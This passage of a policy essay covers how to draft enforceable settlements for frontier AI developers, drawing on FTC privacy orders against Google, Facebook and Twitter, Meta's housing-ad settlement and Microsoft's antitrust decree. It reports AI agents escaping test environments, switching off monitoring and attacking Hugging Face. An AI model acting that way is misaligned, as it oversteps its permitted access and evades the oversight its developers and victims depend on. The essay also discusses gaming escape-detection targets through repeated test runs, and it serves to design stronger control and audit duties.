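Milch and Bieler (2020), in *A New Decade and New Cybersecurity Orders at the FTC*, noticed that the word "reasonable" had almost disappeared from the security duties in the agency's new orders, a change the FTC had not announced. The orders still required a comprehensive program, but they listed safeguards that the company had to adopt "at a minimum," which leaves open what else the FTC might demand. Milch and Bieler think this invites the same dispute between experts. They are right about the open-ended duty, but a judge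 can enforce the listed safeguards without deciding what a good security program looks like, for example by finding out whether the company encrypted its files. A drafter who wants a general duty should therefore write the specific ones so that each remains enforceable if a court strikes down the general one.

### Four kinds of duty

Most duties in a settlement ban an act or require a process, a measured result or disclosure. These four kinds of duty differ in what the government has to prove.

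| Kind of duty | AI safety example | What the government must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Do not connect a hacking test to the internet | A connection existed |
| Required process | Have a separate team review each test environment before use | A test began without a review |
| Measured outcome | Detect at least 95 percent of staged escape attempts | The detection rate was lower |
| Disclosure | Report each loss-of-control incident to the state within 72 hours | An incident happened and no report arrived in time |

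A ban is the easiest duty to enforce, but a company can often replace what was banned. Facebook once let housing advertisers aim their ads at people who resembled their existing customers. After a 2019 settlement with fair housing groups, it replaced this tool with one that ignored traits such as sex. An outside audit still found biased results, according to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025). In 2022 the Justice Department made the company stop using the replacement for housing ads too. A ban on one method of testing or training AI could go out of date even faster.

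A required process makes sense when nobody knows the right answer in advance. The FTC has relied on such duties for decades, including in its order that Facebook run a privacy program. The danger is that a company will carry out the process only superficially. In 2010 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid came under an FTC order that required it to make sure its contractors protected personal data. The FTC later alleged that Rite Aid had conducted many of its contractor security assessments orally and had no documents to support them. A process duty should therefore specify who does the work and what written record they must leave.

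Even a well-documented process may change little if employees are paid to ignore it. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Litigating Platform Design* (2025), a draft that sorts remedies from nearly 100 cases and settlements, notes that staff training appears throughout FTC orders but is unlikely to change a company's business incentives. Settlements with opioid companies did target incentives, ending pay schemes that rewarded employees for selling more of the drugs. An AI developer could similarly agree not to tie its safety testers' bonuses to launch dates.

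Companies spend little on disclosure and accept it more readily than limits on their products. It works badly when it depends on busy consumers reading a warning, as with loans or phone contracts. It is more promising for AI safety, where reports can go to a government office with engineers who can make more use of them. But the drafter has to specify what a report must contain, or the state may get little more than a count of incidents, as Bonta says happened with OpenAI's losses of control. A useful clause would require each report to include the date, the model, the systems it reached, the safeguards in place and the original logs.

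### The case for measuring results

The legal scholar Lauren Willis argues that governments should spend less effort telling companies what to do and more specifying the results (Willis's 2017 article on this is abstracted in Public Citizen's *Lauren Willis Article on Ordering Firms to Eradicate Their Own Fraud*). Agencies often dictate a company's disclosures and sales processes in great detail, but the company can follow every instruction and still deceive people. The company "gets the last move," as Willis (2023) writes in *Consumer-Facing Competition Remedies*, and can test thousands of versions of a web page and keep the one that complies but still misleads.

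Willis's alternative resembles a pollution limit, which caps a factory's emissions but lets the factory decide how to meet the cap. *Is time up for mandated disclosure?*, from the FCA, the British financial regulator, describes how this could work in consumer finance. Independent experts would periodically test whether a sample of a firm's customers understood the costs and risks of what they had bought. If too many did not, the firm could face a fine or lose the right to enforce the terms they had misunderstood, so it would profit from making things clear. Willis concedes that nobody yet knows how well this would work in competition law.

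The Justice Department has negotiated a duty of this kind for an AI system. In June 2022 it sued Meta, alleging that its algorithms for choosing who sees housing ads discriminated by race and sex, and settled the case within days. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc*. Meta also agreed to build a system that would make the audience that saw each ad more like the audience eligible to see it.

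The parties measured the gap with a number they called variance. For each group *g*, let *E* be its share of the eligible audience, weighted by how many ads of any kind those people had recently seen, and let *D* be its share of the times the ad was shown. Then

variance = ½ × the sum over all groups of |*E* − *D*|.

Among housing ads shown at least 1,000 times, Meta had to keep variance at or below 10 percent by sex for 91.7 percent of ads and by estimated race for 81 percent. If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience but men get 40 percent of the showings, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10 percent. Meta and the Justice Department agreed on these targets in January 2023, after Meta had built the system. Waiting let them base the targets on what the system could do, and the risk was reasonable because the department had kept the right to end the settlement and return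 to court if the system was inadequate. The department said that court oversight would last until June 2026.

Meta's correction did what the duty required. Imana and colleagues ran 36 pairs of identical ads for things like golf and hair products, labeling one ad in each pair as a housing ad so that Meta's system would correct its delivery. In all 18 pairs that measured race, variance was above 10 percent without the correction and below 10 percent with it. They had to estimate the eligible audience from the corrected ads themselves, which probably makes the system look slightly better than it is.

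The researchers also found evidence, from a single ad, that Meta corrected much more where it had promised a court a numerical target. Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, with no agreed target. When the researchers labeled the hair product ad as housing, about 43 to 44 percent of the users who saw it were Black. When they labeled it as a job or credit ad, the figure was 55 to 60 percent, close to the 60 to 65 percent with no label.

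### How companies can game a measure

Imana and colleagues also showed how Meta could meet its targets without helping many people. The settlement counted showings instead of individuals, so an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have had no variance. It also counted every ad equally. Using data on political ads, the researchers calculated that if Meta left the largest 19 percent of ads uncorrected, as the race target permitted, almost 79 percent of all showings would go uncorrected. They did not show that Meta had done this. They also found that correction reduced the number of people an ad reached by about 10 percent on average and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12 percent, which the targets did not measure.

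Gaming can also make the underlying problem worse. A 2003 study by the economist David Dranove and colleagues found that after New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery, providers became choosier about whom they operated on, and sicker patients fared worse. An AI developer judged by its number of incidents could similarly run fewer dangerous tests or look less carefully for incidents.

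A developer can game a safety target by repeating the test. Suppose it must detect 95 of 100 staged escape attempts, but its monitoring catches only 90 percent on average. It has about a 6 percent chance of passing any one test by luck. If it can take the test ten times and submit its best result, the chance rises to about 45 percent. A clause with a numerical target should therefore fix the number of test runs and require the developer to report all of them. Outsiders should write the staged escape attempts and keep them secret, or the developer will tune its monitoring to the ones it has seen.

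The disasters that matter most in AI safety are too rare to measure directly. If testers see a model make no escapes in *n* runs, they can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that a model escapes less than once in 10,000 runs, they would need about 30,000 runs without an escape, under conditions that resemble real use. A ban or a required process is therefore usually better for rare and severe events than a duty defined by a measured outcome, which suits things that can be tested often, such as how well monitoring catches staged attacks.

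### What AI agreements have required so far

The FTC's 2023 settlement with Rite Aid used all four kinds of duty. The FTC alleged that for eight years the company had used facial recognition to look for shoplifters without testing its accuracy. The system produced thousands of false matches, and employees followed, searched and publicly accused innocent customers. Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology* reports that the settlement barred the company from using such systems in stores or online for five years. If it later used a similar system to identify customers by their faces or other physical traits, it would have to tell them and, as the Knight-Georgetown Institute notes, test the system's accuracy every year. It would also have to stop using the system if it could not control the risks to consumers.

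That last duty is the most relevant to a frontier developer, because it makes continued use of an AI system depend on safety. A drafter would need to replace "cannot control the risks" with a specific test result. The five-year ban is harder to apply to a frontier developer, because Rite Aid could sell medicine and shampoo without facial recognition, while a developer that had to give up its models for five years would have little left to sell. Rite Aid closed its last stores in 2025, so the order was never fully tested.

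Rite Aid also had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms built from them. The FTC had already imposed this remedy, often called *algorithmic disgorgement*, on the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica in 2019 and on Everalbum in 2021. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. Deleting only the pictures would have let it keep the models it had built from them, so the FTC made it delete those too.

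Model deletion is easy to state but very hard to apply to a frontier model, which learns from an enormous mix of sources. A court might have to destroy the whole model because of a small share of improperly held data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) discusses an alternative, unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular data without retraining the whole model. A court would still have to decide whether the method was feasible and effective. Compliance would also be hard to check, because *Verification of Machine Unlearning Is Fragile* (2024) showed that a developer could pass common checks while keeping the influence of data it claimed to have removed.

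Deletion also fits a data violation better than a safety failure. If California made OpenAI delete the models that attacked Hugging Face, investigators would lose evidence about why the models did it. An order to store the models securely and let only named investigators run them would be more useful. Deletion could follow once the investigators had finished.

X, the social network, accepted a narrower restriction on training data. In August 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked the Irish High Court to stop X from training its chatbot, Grok, on Europeans' public posts. X undertook not to use posts it had processed between May 7 and August 1 of that year, and a month later it made the undertaking permanent. The undertaking is clearly drafted because it names the data, the dates and the forbidden use. But the terms the regulator announced did not mention models X might already have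 trained on the posts. A similar clause for a frontier developer could forbid training on particular material, such as detailed instructions for making biological weapons, but it should also cover models already trained on that material.

Pieces Technologies sold hospitals an AI product that summarized patients' conditions, and advertised that it made severe errors less than once in 100,000 outputs. The Texas attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate, which the company denied. In a 2024 assurance of voluntary compliance, Pieces agreed to explain what such figures mean and how it calculates them, or to hire an independent auditor to check its claims. It also agreed to warn customers about known harmful uses. The duty to explain would be easy to apply to frontier developers, which publish safety scores that outsiders often cannot interpret without knowing which tests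 the developer ran and how it counted failures.

In January 2026 Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, closed its case against the companies behind the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek after they made a similar promise to warn users more clearly that the chatbot can make things up. Such warnings may help someone who asks about a medicine, but they would not help Hugging Face, which was not using OpenAI's product when the agents attacked.

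The most useful template for a frontier developer's duties may come from a private lawsuit. Music publishers sued Anthropic because its chatbot, Claude, reproduced song lyrics. In January 2025 a federal judge in California approved a stipulation, an agreement between the parties on part of the case, in which Anthropic promised to keep its existing copyright guardrails and apply them to new models. Anthropic can change how the guardrails work as long as it does not materially reduce their effectiveness. If the publishers report a failure, Anthropic must investigate quickly and either explain in detail what it will do or say that it will not act.

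This arrangement avoids naming a technology that will soon be obsolete, and it covers models built after the parties signed. A state could use the same approach to stop a developer from weakening its monitoring when it replaces a model. The phrase "materially reduce" is a weakness, because experts could dispute its meaning as easily as that of "reasonable." The parties could fix that by measuring the old safeguards before the order takes effect and making the result the minimum for every new version.

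### Rewriting a vague clause

Suppose that the first draft of a settlement with a frontier developer contains this sentence:

> The Company shall maintain adequate safeguards when testing models.

It would fail Tjoflat's imaginary hearing at once, because the experts would disagree about "adequate." The complaint is the best place to look for a replacement. California's complaint against OpenAI points to isolation:

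> The Company shall isolate models from the internet during testing.

This is clearer but far too broad. It would stop a developer from testing whether a model can book a flight, which is no reason for alarm. The drafter has to define the dangerous tests, preferably by what the company does in them, since the names of models change every few months:

> "Covered Test" means any run in which a model can execute code and the Company has instructed it to find or exploit weaknesses in computer systems.

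"Isolate" also needs work. One engineer may think that a firewall with a few exceptions is isolation, and another may not. The order should describe the forbidden connection and make the company list any exceptions before the test starts:

> During a Covered Test, the Company shall not allow a model to connect to any computer outside the test environment, except those the Company listed in writing before the test.

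The developer will object that a model might escape through a flaw nobody knew about. The objection is fair, and it has legal weight, because a judge can hold a company in contempt only if it was able to comply. The state could insist on the absolute ban and expect to give up something else for it. A better bargain may be to add duties that the company can always carry out. One is to try the locks before each test:

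> Before each Covered Test, an employee who did not build the test environment shall attempt every type of connection listed in Appendix A, which is part of this order. If an unlisted connection succeeds, the Company shall not begin the test.

Another is to stop a test that has gone wrong. The obvious wording would give the company 30 minutes from when it learns of an escape. But under that wording a company with poor monitoring, which might learn of an escape days late, as OpenAI says it did, would have more time to act. The clock should start with the escape:

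> If a model makes an unlisted connection, the Company shall stop the test within 30 minutes of the connection, whether or not any employee has noticed it.

A company can meet that deadline only if its monitoring works, so the clause doesn't need to specify how to build it. The 30-minute deadline is negotiable, and engineers should check what is achievable before anyone signs.

The state also needs evidence, and a developer whose agents have switched off monitoring cannot rely on records that those agents can reach:

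> The Company shall record all connections during a Covered Test in a log that the model cannot alter, and shall keep the log for five years. Running a Covered Test without a complete log is a violation.

At a contempt hearing, the state would now present the log, or show that there isn't one. The company could still argue that a run was not a Covered Test, or that the log recorded a connection that never happened, but a judge can settle both points from evidence. The new wording would not cover a model that persuaded an employee to carry its code out of the building, or one that escaped while doing ordinary office work. Each needs its own clause, because adding "and other adequate safeguards" at the end would bring back the original problem.

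## Relying on outside assessors: the FTC's orders against Google, Facebook and Twitter

The FTC told Congress in 2019 that it had about 40 people working full time on privacy and data security, so it leaves most of the checking of compliance with its orders in those areas to assessors. An assessor is an outside firm, usually hired and paid by the company, that reports periodically on the company's compliance. The FTC relied on assessors in its 2011 and 2012 orders against Google, Facebook and Twitter. All three companies broke their orders, and each time someone other than the assessor revealed the violation.

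### Google

Google launched a social network called Buzz in February 2010. It turned people's Gmail contact lists into networks that were public at first, according to ITPro's *Google pays $22.5m to settle Apple Safari user tracking charges*. An advocacy group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), complained to the FTC, which accused Google of deceiving its users and announced a settlement in March 2011. The order, which became final that October, bars Google from misrepresenting its privacy practices. It also requires Google to run a comprehensive privacy program and have outside assessors check it every two years for 20 years. Google must also get users' opt-in consent before sharing their data with third parties in new ways, according to *Google-FTC Settlement Demonstrates the Privacy Risks of Generating Buzz*.

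Google broke the order within months. It had told users of Apple's Safari browser that their default settings would block its tracking cookies, small files that let advertisers follow people from site to site. Jonathan Mayer, a graduate student at Stanford, discovered that Google was getting around those settings. The *Wall Street Journal* published the story in February 2012, as Inside Privacy's *FTC Approves $22.5 Million Consent Decree* recounts. Google said the tracking was inadvertent and blamed an outdated help page from 2009. In August it agreed to disable the cookies and pay $22.5 million, then the largest penalty the FTC had obtained for breach of an order.

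### Facebook

Facebook's order became final in August 2012. The FTC had alleged, among other things, that Facebook told users that outside apps would get only the data the apps needed, when they could get nearly all of users' data. The order barred further deception and required Facebook to get users' consent before overriding their privacy settings. Like Google, Facebook also had to run a privacy program and submit to assessments every two years.

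Chopra (2019) writes in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* that, within months of the final order, Facebook changed its privacy pages in a way that hid how to stop apps from collecting data through a user's friends. He adds that Facebook announced in 2014 that it would end this collection, but let existing developers continue for at least another year and some favored ones until 2018. According to internal documents, Facebook let apps take excessive data if they spent enough on advertising, and cut off apps that spent less.

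One of the developers it let continue was working for Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. A few hundred thousand people took the developer's personality quiz, which also collected their friends' data, and Cambridge Analytica obtained data on as many as 87 million users. The *Guardian* reported in December 2015 that the firm was using Facebook data, but the FTC opened its investigation only in March 2018, after a former employee of the firm told newspapers what had happened. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a much longer order.

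### Twitter

Twitter's order was about security. In 2009 intruders twice took administrative control of the site, once by guessing an employee's weak password, and sent a fake message from Barack Obama's account. The FTC's order, finalized in March 2011, barred Twitter from misleading people about how it protected their private information and required a security program, with an assessment every two years for ten years.

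From May 2013 to September 2019, Twitter asked people for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, then let advertisers use this information to target ads. More than 140 million people provided it. Twitter itself disclosed the practice in October 2019 and called it inadvertent. In May 2022 it paid $150 million and accepted a new 20-year order covering privacy as well as security.

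Three months later, Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, alleged that the company had never complied with the 2011 order. Twitter said the complaint was full of inaccuracies. Zatko told a Senate committee that the FTC was overmatched and left companies to evaluate themselves.

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and soon laid off about half its staff. The company's top privacy, security and compliance officers resigned within two weeks. The FTC sent a long series of demands for information, including about journalists to whom Musk had given access to company records, and sought to question Musk under oath. In July 2023 the company, now called X, complained of harassment and asked a federal court to end or change the order. It relied partly on testimony from a partner at Ernst & Young, its assessor, who had felt that FTC staff were trying to influence the firm's conclusions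 before the work began. The judge denied the request that November. The testimony suggests that an assessor may need protection from the government as well as from the company.

| Company | Breach | Who exposed it | How long it had lasted | From exposure to penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Tracked Safari users it had promised not to track | A graduate student and a newspaper | Months | 6 months |
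| Facebook | Let apps collect data that users thought was private | A whistleblower and newspapers | More than 5 years | 16 months |
| Twitter | Used security phone numbers for advertising | The company | More than 6 years | 31 months |

Google's breach probably surfaced fastest because outsiders could see it. Mayer needed only a browser and the skill to inspect cookies, whereas Facebook's deals with developers and Twitter's handling of phone numbers were largely hidden inside the companies. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but a frontier developer's internal tests are even harder for outsiders to see. The public learned of the Hugging Face attack because the victim noticed it. OpenAI has not described most of the 80-odd other occasions on which it says it lost control of its agents.

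### How an assessment works

The orders required assessments, although the FTC's announcement of the Google settlement promised "audits" and an FTC official, David Vladeck, said that auditors would come in and make sure the companies kept their commitments. According to IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy*, an audit measures a company against criteria fixed in advance, while an assessment certifies that the company meets a standard it set for itself. The World Privacy Forum, an advocacy group, later criticized FTC staff who confused the two.

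Megan Gray, a lawyer who had worked at the FTC, gives the fullest account of the process in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (2018), which draws on heavily censored public copies of the Google and Facebook reports. First, the company chooses and pays an assessor, subject to the FTC's approval. Google and Facebook both chose the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). The company's managers then write a list of *assertions*, statements about the privacy controls the company has in place. The assessor looks for evidence that those controls exist and operate. Finally, the assessor signs an opinion on whether the controls worked well enough over the period to provide "reasonable assurance" that the company protected people's data.

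The value of an assessment depends on which assertions it tests. Google's list contained seven, including that it had a written privacy program, employees who worked on it and a procedure for dealing with risks. To confirm them, PwC established that Google had a privacy policy, trained some of its staff and gave managers a form to complete when a privacy problem arose. The accounting profession already had a detailed set of privacy criteria, but both companies used their own lists. Gray quotes a security expert who compared a similar certification to letting a company "design their own high-jump bar" and then certifying that it had jumped over it.

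The tests can also be shallow. If management asserts that employees must use strong passwords, an assessor can read the password policy and report that it exists, while an auditor would try to open an account with a weak password. In MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* (2019), a congressional aide similarly says that an assessor checks whether new employees took the privacy training but not whether they follow the rules afterward.

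The legal scholar Chris Hoofnagle had reached similar conclusions two years before Gray. Hoofnagle (2016) examined the reports on Google and on TRENDnet, a maker of home security cameras, and found that they were not enough to make companies protect privacy and keep their promises. He noted that Google's first public report had only 22 pages to cover everything from email to YouTube. According to the abstract in Public Citizen's *Hoofnagle on the FTC’s Privacy Assessments*, regulators abroad also depend on these reports, because they count on the FTC to oversee American companies that serve their citizens.

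Gray couldn't see the censored passages, which may have described some of the work that seemed missing, but her main criticism doesn't depend on them. Most privacy violations the FTC pursues involve things the company overlooked or failed to explain, and an assessor who starts from management's list of controls will rarely find something that management left off it.

### What the assessors reported during the breaches

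PwC's first report on Google covered the months in which the company was tracking Safari users. According to MLex, PwC concluded that Google "has implemented and maintains a comprehensive Privacy Program." The public version of the report does not mention Safari, although a national newspaper had reported the tracking on its front page. Google's program may well have been comprehensive on paper, but the order also banned deception, and PwC had not agreed to check whether each of Google's public statements was true.

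Facebook's case is more troubling because PwC did notice a problem. Facebook gave phone makers such as BlackBerry and Samsung special access to its users' profiles, including those of people who believed they had blocked outside sharing. The makers first had to go through a certification process. In its first report to the FTC, in 2013, PwC noted that Facebook had supplied little evidence that it checked what the makers told it. PwC wrote that the lack of monitoring made it harder to detect privacy settings that did not work properly.

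Facebook then changed the control so that it only had to get the phone makers to agree to its data policy, rather than validate what they did. PwC tested this easier requirement in the next two assessments and recorded no exceptions, according to a 2018 letter from Facebook to Senator Ron Wyden. Whether the access broke the 2012 order is disputed, because Facebook argued that the phone makers counted as its service providers. But the FTC had the original warning for five years before the *New York Times* revealed the extent of the arrangement.

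At the time, the public heard mostly good news about the assessments. In 2013 Facebook said its first assessment had found that its program met or exceeded the order's requirements. Facebook also said the redacted part did not change the findings, according to IAPP's *Will public release of privacy audits be the wave of the future*. PwC's third report covered February 2015 to February 2017. By then Facebook knew that Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data, but PwC again found Facebook's controls effective, according to 9to5Mac's *PwC audit gave Facebook’s privacy protections a pass*.

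Secrecy made these weaknesses harder to find. EPIC (2012) had to use the Freedom of Information Act to get Google's first report, and the FTC withheld the parts that described how PwC had tested the controls and which types of personal data Google collected. Facebook's order required it to send the FTC its later assessments only if the agency asked. Outsiders cannot tell whether an assessment was thorough if they cannot see what the assessor tested, though companies have a fair claim to keep trade secrets out of public reports.

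A company can also use a favorable report to defend itself. In 2015, when the FTC accused the identity protection company LifeLock of breaking an order, Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen dissented, arguing that the agency should not fault security that an outside assessor had approved. Ohlhausen lost the vote, but any company with a favorable report can make the same argument. A settlement should therefore specify that such a report is not a defense.

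The FTC had already used better designs in other orders. Its 2016 order against Herbalife, a nutrition company that sells through a network of distributors, let the agency object to the compliance auditor's work plan and budget and dismiss the auditor. In 2017 the FTC penalized Upromise, a college savings service, partly for submitting assessments that were too narrow. The new order required Upromise to get the agency's approval for the scope and design of future assessments, as well as for the assessor. Vladeck told MLex in 2019 that "we probably would write them differently" now.

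### What the 2019 Facebook order changed

The FTC wrote Facebook's next order differently. *Statement of Chairman Joe Simons and Commissioners Noah Joshua Phillips* (Simons, Phillips and Wilson, 2019) describes its five overlapping channels of oversight, designed so that one could catch what another missed.

The most important change was that the assessor now has to rely mainly on facts it gathers through its own sampling and testing. It must also send every report to the FTC, which approves the assessor and can remove one who does poor work. Facebook also has to write a privacy review before it introduces or changes a product, listing the risks, the safeguards it chose and the ones it considered but rejected. The assessor sees these reviews in a quarterly report. Because the reviews record decisions as the company makes them, it would be harder for managers to give a different account of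 them later.

Facebook's board had to create a privacy committee of independent directors, who meet the assessor at least every quarter without management present. Removing one of them for good-faith work on the committee takes two-thirds of the shareholder votes, more than Mark Zuckerberg, the company's founder and chief executive, controls. Zuckerberg and designated compliance officers must separately certify every quarter that the privacy program complies with the order, and every year that the company complies with the order as a whole. They can personally face civil and criminal penalties for a knowingly false certification.

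The order also gives the FTC ways to get information without relying on the assessor. If someone compromises the data of 500 or more users, Facebook must report it to the FTC and the assessor within 30 days, and then every 30 days until the incident is resolved. The FTC can also demand documents and testimony as a party to a federal lawsuit could, without first filing a new case.

### The dissents and the majority's reply

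The three Republican commissioners voted for the settlement and the two Democrats, Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Slaughter, voted against it. Chopra argued that the order mostly required paperwork. Facebook could still decide how much data to collect and what to do with it, as long as it documented its reasons. Chopra compared this to ordering car makers to document the pros and cons of seat belts and decide for themselves whether to install them. The assessor had to judge the privacy program's effectiveness but had no benchmark for it.

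Chopra's dissent applied the order to Facebook's plan to integrate Messenger, WhatsApp and Instagram. The order required Facebook to describe the risks and its consent procedures, "if any," but did not forbid the integration or require users' consent. The privacy committee only received briefings, so it could not veto the plan. Chopra thought Zuckerberg's certifications were worthwhile but limited, since they covered only whether the company had followed these procedures.

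Chopra also objected that the settlement released Facebook from all claims that it had broken the 2012 order before June 12, 2019, including violations the FTC had not discovered. The settlement also protected Zuckerberg and other executives, although the majority could not cite any occasion when the agency had questioned one of them under oath. Chopra suspected that the $5 billion penalty was less than Facebook had gained from the violations.

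Slaughter would have sued both Facebook and Zuckerberg. She thought the settlement would not deter future violations and would give the FTC only slightly more insight into the company while "the public remains entirely in the dark" (MIT Technology Review, *Forget the fine, we should have taken Facebook to court*). According to the article, Facebook's share price rose when news of the penalty leaked, which suggests that investors had feared something worse.

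The majority answered that the dissenters were comparing the settlement with an ideal order that no court would have granted. The largest penalty a court had awarded the FTC in a contested consumer protection case was $168 million, against the satellite television company Dish Network. The majority argued that a judge would probably not have changed Facebook's board structure, because the FTC had not alleged that it was illegal, and that limits on how much data companies may collect were a matter for Congress. It called the release an ordinary bargaining chip. A federal judge approved the settlement in April 2020 but sharply criticized Facebook's alleged conduct, according to *Judge Warns Facebook in Approving Record $5B Fine for Alleged Privacy Violations* (2020).

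The majority was probably right that a trial would not have produced a privacy committee or quarterly certifications, but that doesn't answer Chopra's point about benchmarks. Even with better evidence, an assessor needs a benchmark to compare it with, and experts can disagree about what counts as "effective" just as they can about "reasonable" in LabMD. The FTC could have bargained for a few measurable duties, such as a limit on how long an outside app may keep data about a user's friends, without regulating Facebook's whole business.

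Releasing unknown claims matters even more for AI. Such a release most benefits a company that has hidden a violation, and the FTC gave Facebook one even though Chopra doubted that the company had handed over everything it should have. If California settled with OpenAI on similar terms before learning what happened in the 80 other incidents, it could give up claims over events more serious than the one it sued about. The state could instead release only claims over incidents that OpenAI had described in writing.

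### Did the companies behave better?

One argument for the orders is that they made civil penalties possible. The FTC can rarely collect such penalties for a first offense, so without the earlier orders it could not have penalized most of what Google, Facebook and Twitter did. Gray explains that an FTC order also has an advantage over a judge's injunction, because the government can win a penalty for breach by showing that a violation is more likely than not, a lower standard than the one for contempt.

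Orders also create jobs inside a company for people whose work is to object. Meta, formerly Facebook, says it has spent more than $8 billion on its privacy program since 2019 and that more than 3,000 people work mainly on privacy, up from a few hundred. These are the company's own figures, and they don't measure results. Still, the privacy reviews these people conduct did not exist in that form before the order. Even Hoofnagle regards the FTC's activities, mostly its settlements, as "the most important regulation of information privacy in the United States," according to a review, *Chris Jay Hoofnagle, Federal Trade Commission Privacy Law and Policy* (2016).

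Twitter is the best example of an order changing what a company did. In late 2022 Musk wanted to give outside journalists unrestricted access to the company's internal systems. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, wrote to Congress in February 2024 that longtime security employees had stepped in and limited the access, preventing a likely breach of the order. FTC staff had questioned former employees under oath, so the account has some support, but Khan had an interest in showing that the order worked. The episode suggests that an order can make it easier for employees to refuse an instruction, provided that employees who want to refuse still work there.

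Other companies may also learn from penalties. In July 2019 the FTC accused Facebook of using phone numbers it had collected for security to target ads. Twitter, which had been doing the same, stopped in September and disclosed the practice in October. It may have stopped because of the complaint, which its lawyers would have had good reason to read, but the timing could also be a coincidence.

The evidence that users ended up with more privacy is much weaker. Google was still under the Buzz order in 2018, when the Associated Press found that it stored people's locations even after they had turned off a setting called Location History. In 2022, forty states, not the FTC, obtained $391.5 million from Google over its location practices. Facebook's new assessor found serious gaps in its privacy program, which the FTC cited in 2023 when it tried to tighten the order. PwC had given the old program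 three favorable opinions, so the new findings suggest that the redesigned assessment is an improvement, though they reflect badly on Facebook's conduct. Nobody has compared companies under FTC orders with similar companies that were not, so the orders' overall effect is unknown.

The orders were written to outlast most of the products they first covered. Unless the FTC or a court ends them early, Google's will run into the early 2030s, Facebook's until 2040 and Twitter's until 2042.

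### Designing an assessment for a frontier developer

If OpenAI had been under an order like Google's in early 2026, its managers could have asserted that the company had a safety framework, a team that monitored its agents and a procedure for reviewing risks before each test. An assessor could have interviewed the team, read the procedure and signed a favorable opinion without learning whether the monitoring was on during a given test. Press reports suggest that it was off during some tests.

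A useful assessor would start from the risks instead of the company's list. For the Covered Test clause, the assessor would choose a random sample of tests from the developer's computing records and check that each has a complete log. Those records are harder to leave incomplete than a list prepared for the assessor. Just as an assessor can check a password rule by trying to open an account with a weak password, the assessor could also attempt a staged escape without warning the monitoring team and time the team's response.

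The order should specify the tests, so that a developer can't do as Facebook did and replace one it has failed. A developer will sometimes have a good reason to change a control, such as when a new kind of model makes it useless. It could then propose a substitute, but the old test would stay in force until the government approved the new one, and the assessor would report results under both for one period.

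An order must also require someone to act on what the assessor finds. The FTC received PwC's warning about phone makers in a report, but no clause required anyone to respond to it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, another federal agency, did better in its 2016 order against Dwolla, a payments company. The Bureau assumed that any serious audit would find problems and required Dwolla to submit, for the agency's approval, a plan to fix them. An order could give an AI developer 14 days to respond to each finding, or less if the problem affected a test that was still running.

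Choosing an assessor is harder in AI than in privacy. Few organizations can judge whether a frontier model's test environment is secure, and many of those that can depend on developers for income or access to models. An accounting firm would be more independent of the industry but might miss technical problems. The state could choose from several qualified candidates and have the developer pay the cost into an account that neither of them controls. After the Ernst & Young dispute, the government would also be wise to give the assessor any guidance in writing and send the company a copy.

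Even a good assessor will miss problems, and the history of these orders suggests that insiders and outside researchers will find some of them. Gray pointed out that a company under an FTC order has little reason to confess a problem that nobody else is likely to discover. She proposed borrowing from federal sentencing rules, which reduce a company's fine if it has an effective compliance program and reports violations promptly. A settlement could similarly set a lower penalty for an incident the developer reports within 72 hours and a much higher one for an incident the state learns about from someone else. It could also let employees contact the assessor directly and forbid retaliation against those who do.

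The two-year interval between assessments is the easiest part of the FTC's model to reject, because a frontier developer can train, test, release and replace several models in that time. The interval might suit a privacy policy that changes slowly. The Hugging Face attack, however, lasted less than a week. By the time an assessor arrived, the company might have retired the models, rebuilt the test environment and lost the employees who remembered how the original worked.

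## Putting engineers inside: the Microsoft and Google antitrust judgments

An assessor who comes every two years mostly sees what the company has prepared. A technical committee, a small panel of engineers created by a court judgment, can read a company's source code and question its employees whenever it needs to. The company pays for the committee, but the committee reports to the governments that brought the case. The best-known examples come from the antitrust cases against Microsoft, which agreed to its committee in a settlement, and Google, which had one imposed after a trial.

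### The 1995 decree and the word "integrated"

In July 1994 the Justice Department accused Microsoft of using its licenses with computer makers to shut out rival operating systems, and it filed a settlement the same day. The settlement barred Microsoft from making computer makers license another product in order to get Windows, but said this did not prohibit the company from developing "integrated products," a term it left undefined. It did not create a committee to monitor compliance. A court entered the settlement in August 1995 as Microsoft's first antitrust decree.

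Microsoft then required computer makers that wanted Windows 95 to take its web browser, Internet Explorer, as well. In October 1997 the department asked Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson to hold Microsoft in contempt and fine it $1 million a day. Microsoft answered that Windows and the browser were one integrated product. Jackson found the clause too ambiguous for contempt but ordered Microsoft to stop the practice while the case continued. He also appointed a law professor, Lawrence Lessig, to sort out the technical questions.

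In June 1998 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reversed Jackson's order and ended Lessig's appointment. The court read "integrated" to cover any combination that plausibly gave users a benefit they could not get by buying the products separately and combining them. It also doubted that judges were competent to evaluate software design. *An Antitrust Rule for Software Integration*, which examines the ruling, gives reasons why older antitrust law fits software badly: an extra copy costs almost nothing to make, products become more valuable as more people use them, and the technology changes quickly. The article proposes extra steps for courts in such cases.

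The Justice Department had already stopped relying mainly on the decree and, in May 1998, had filed a new and much larger case with 20 states. A similar clause in an order about AI could fail in the same way, because a developer could build a "model" that the order covers into a larger product and argue, as Microsoft did, that the order does not reach the whole. The parties can't predict every future product, but they can agree in advance on a test for what the order covers and on who applies it.

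### Microsoft's committee

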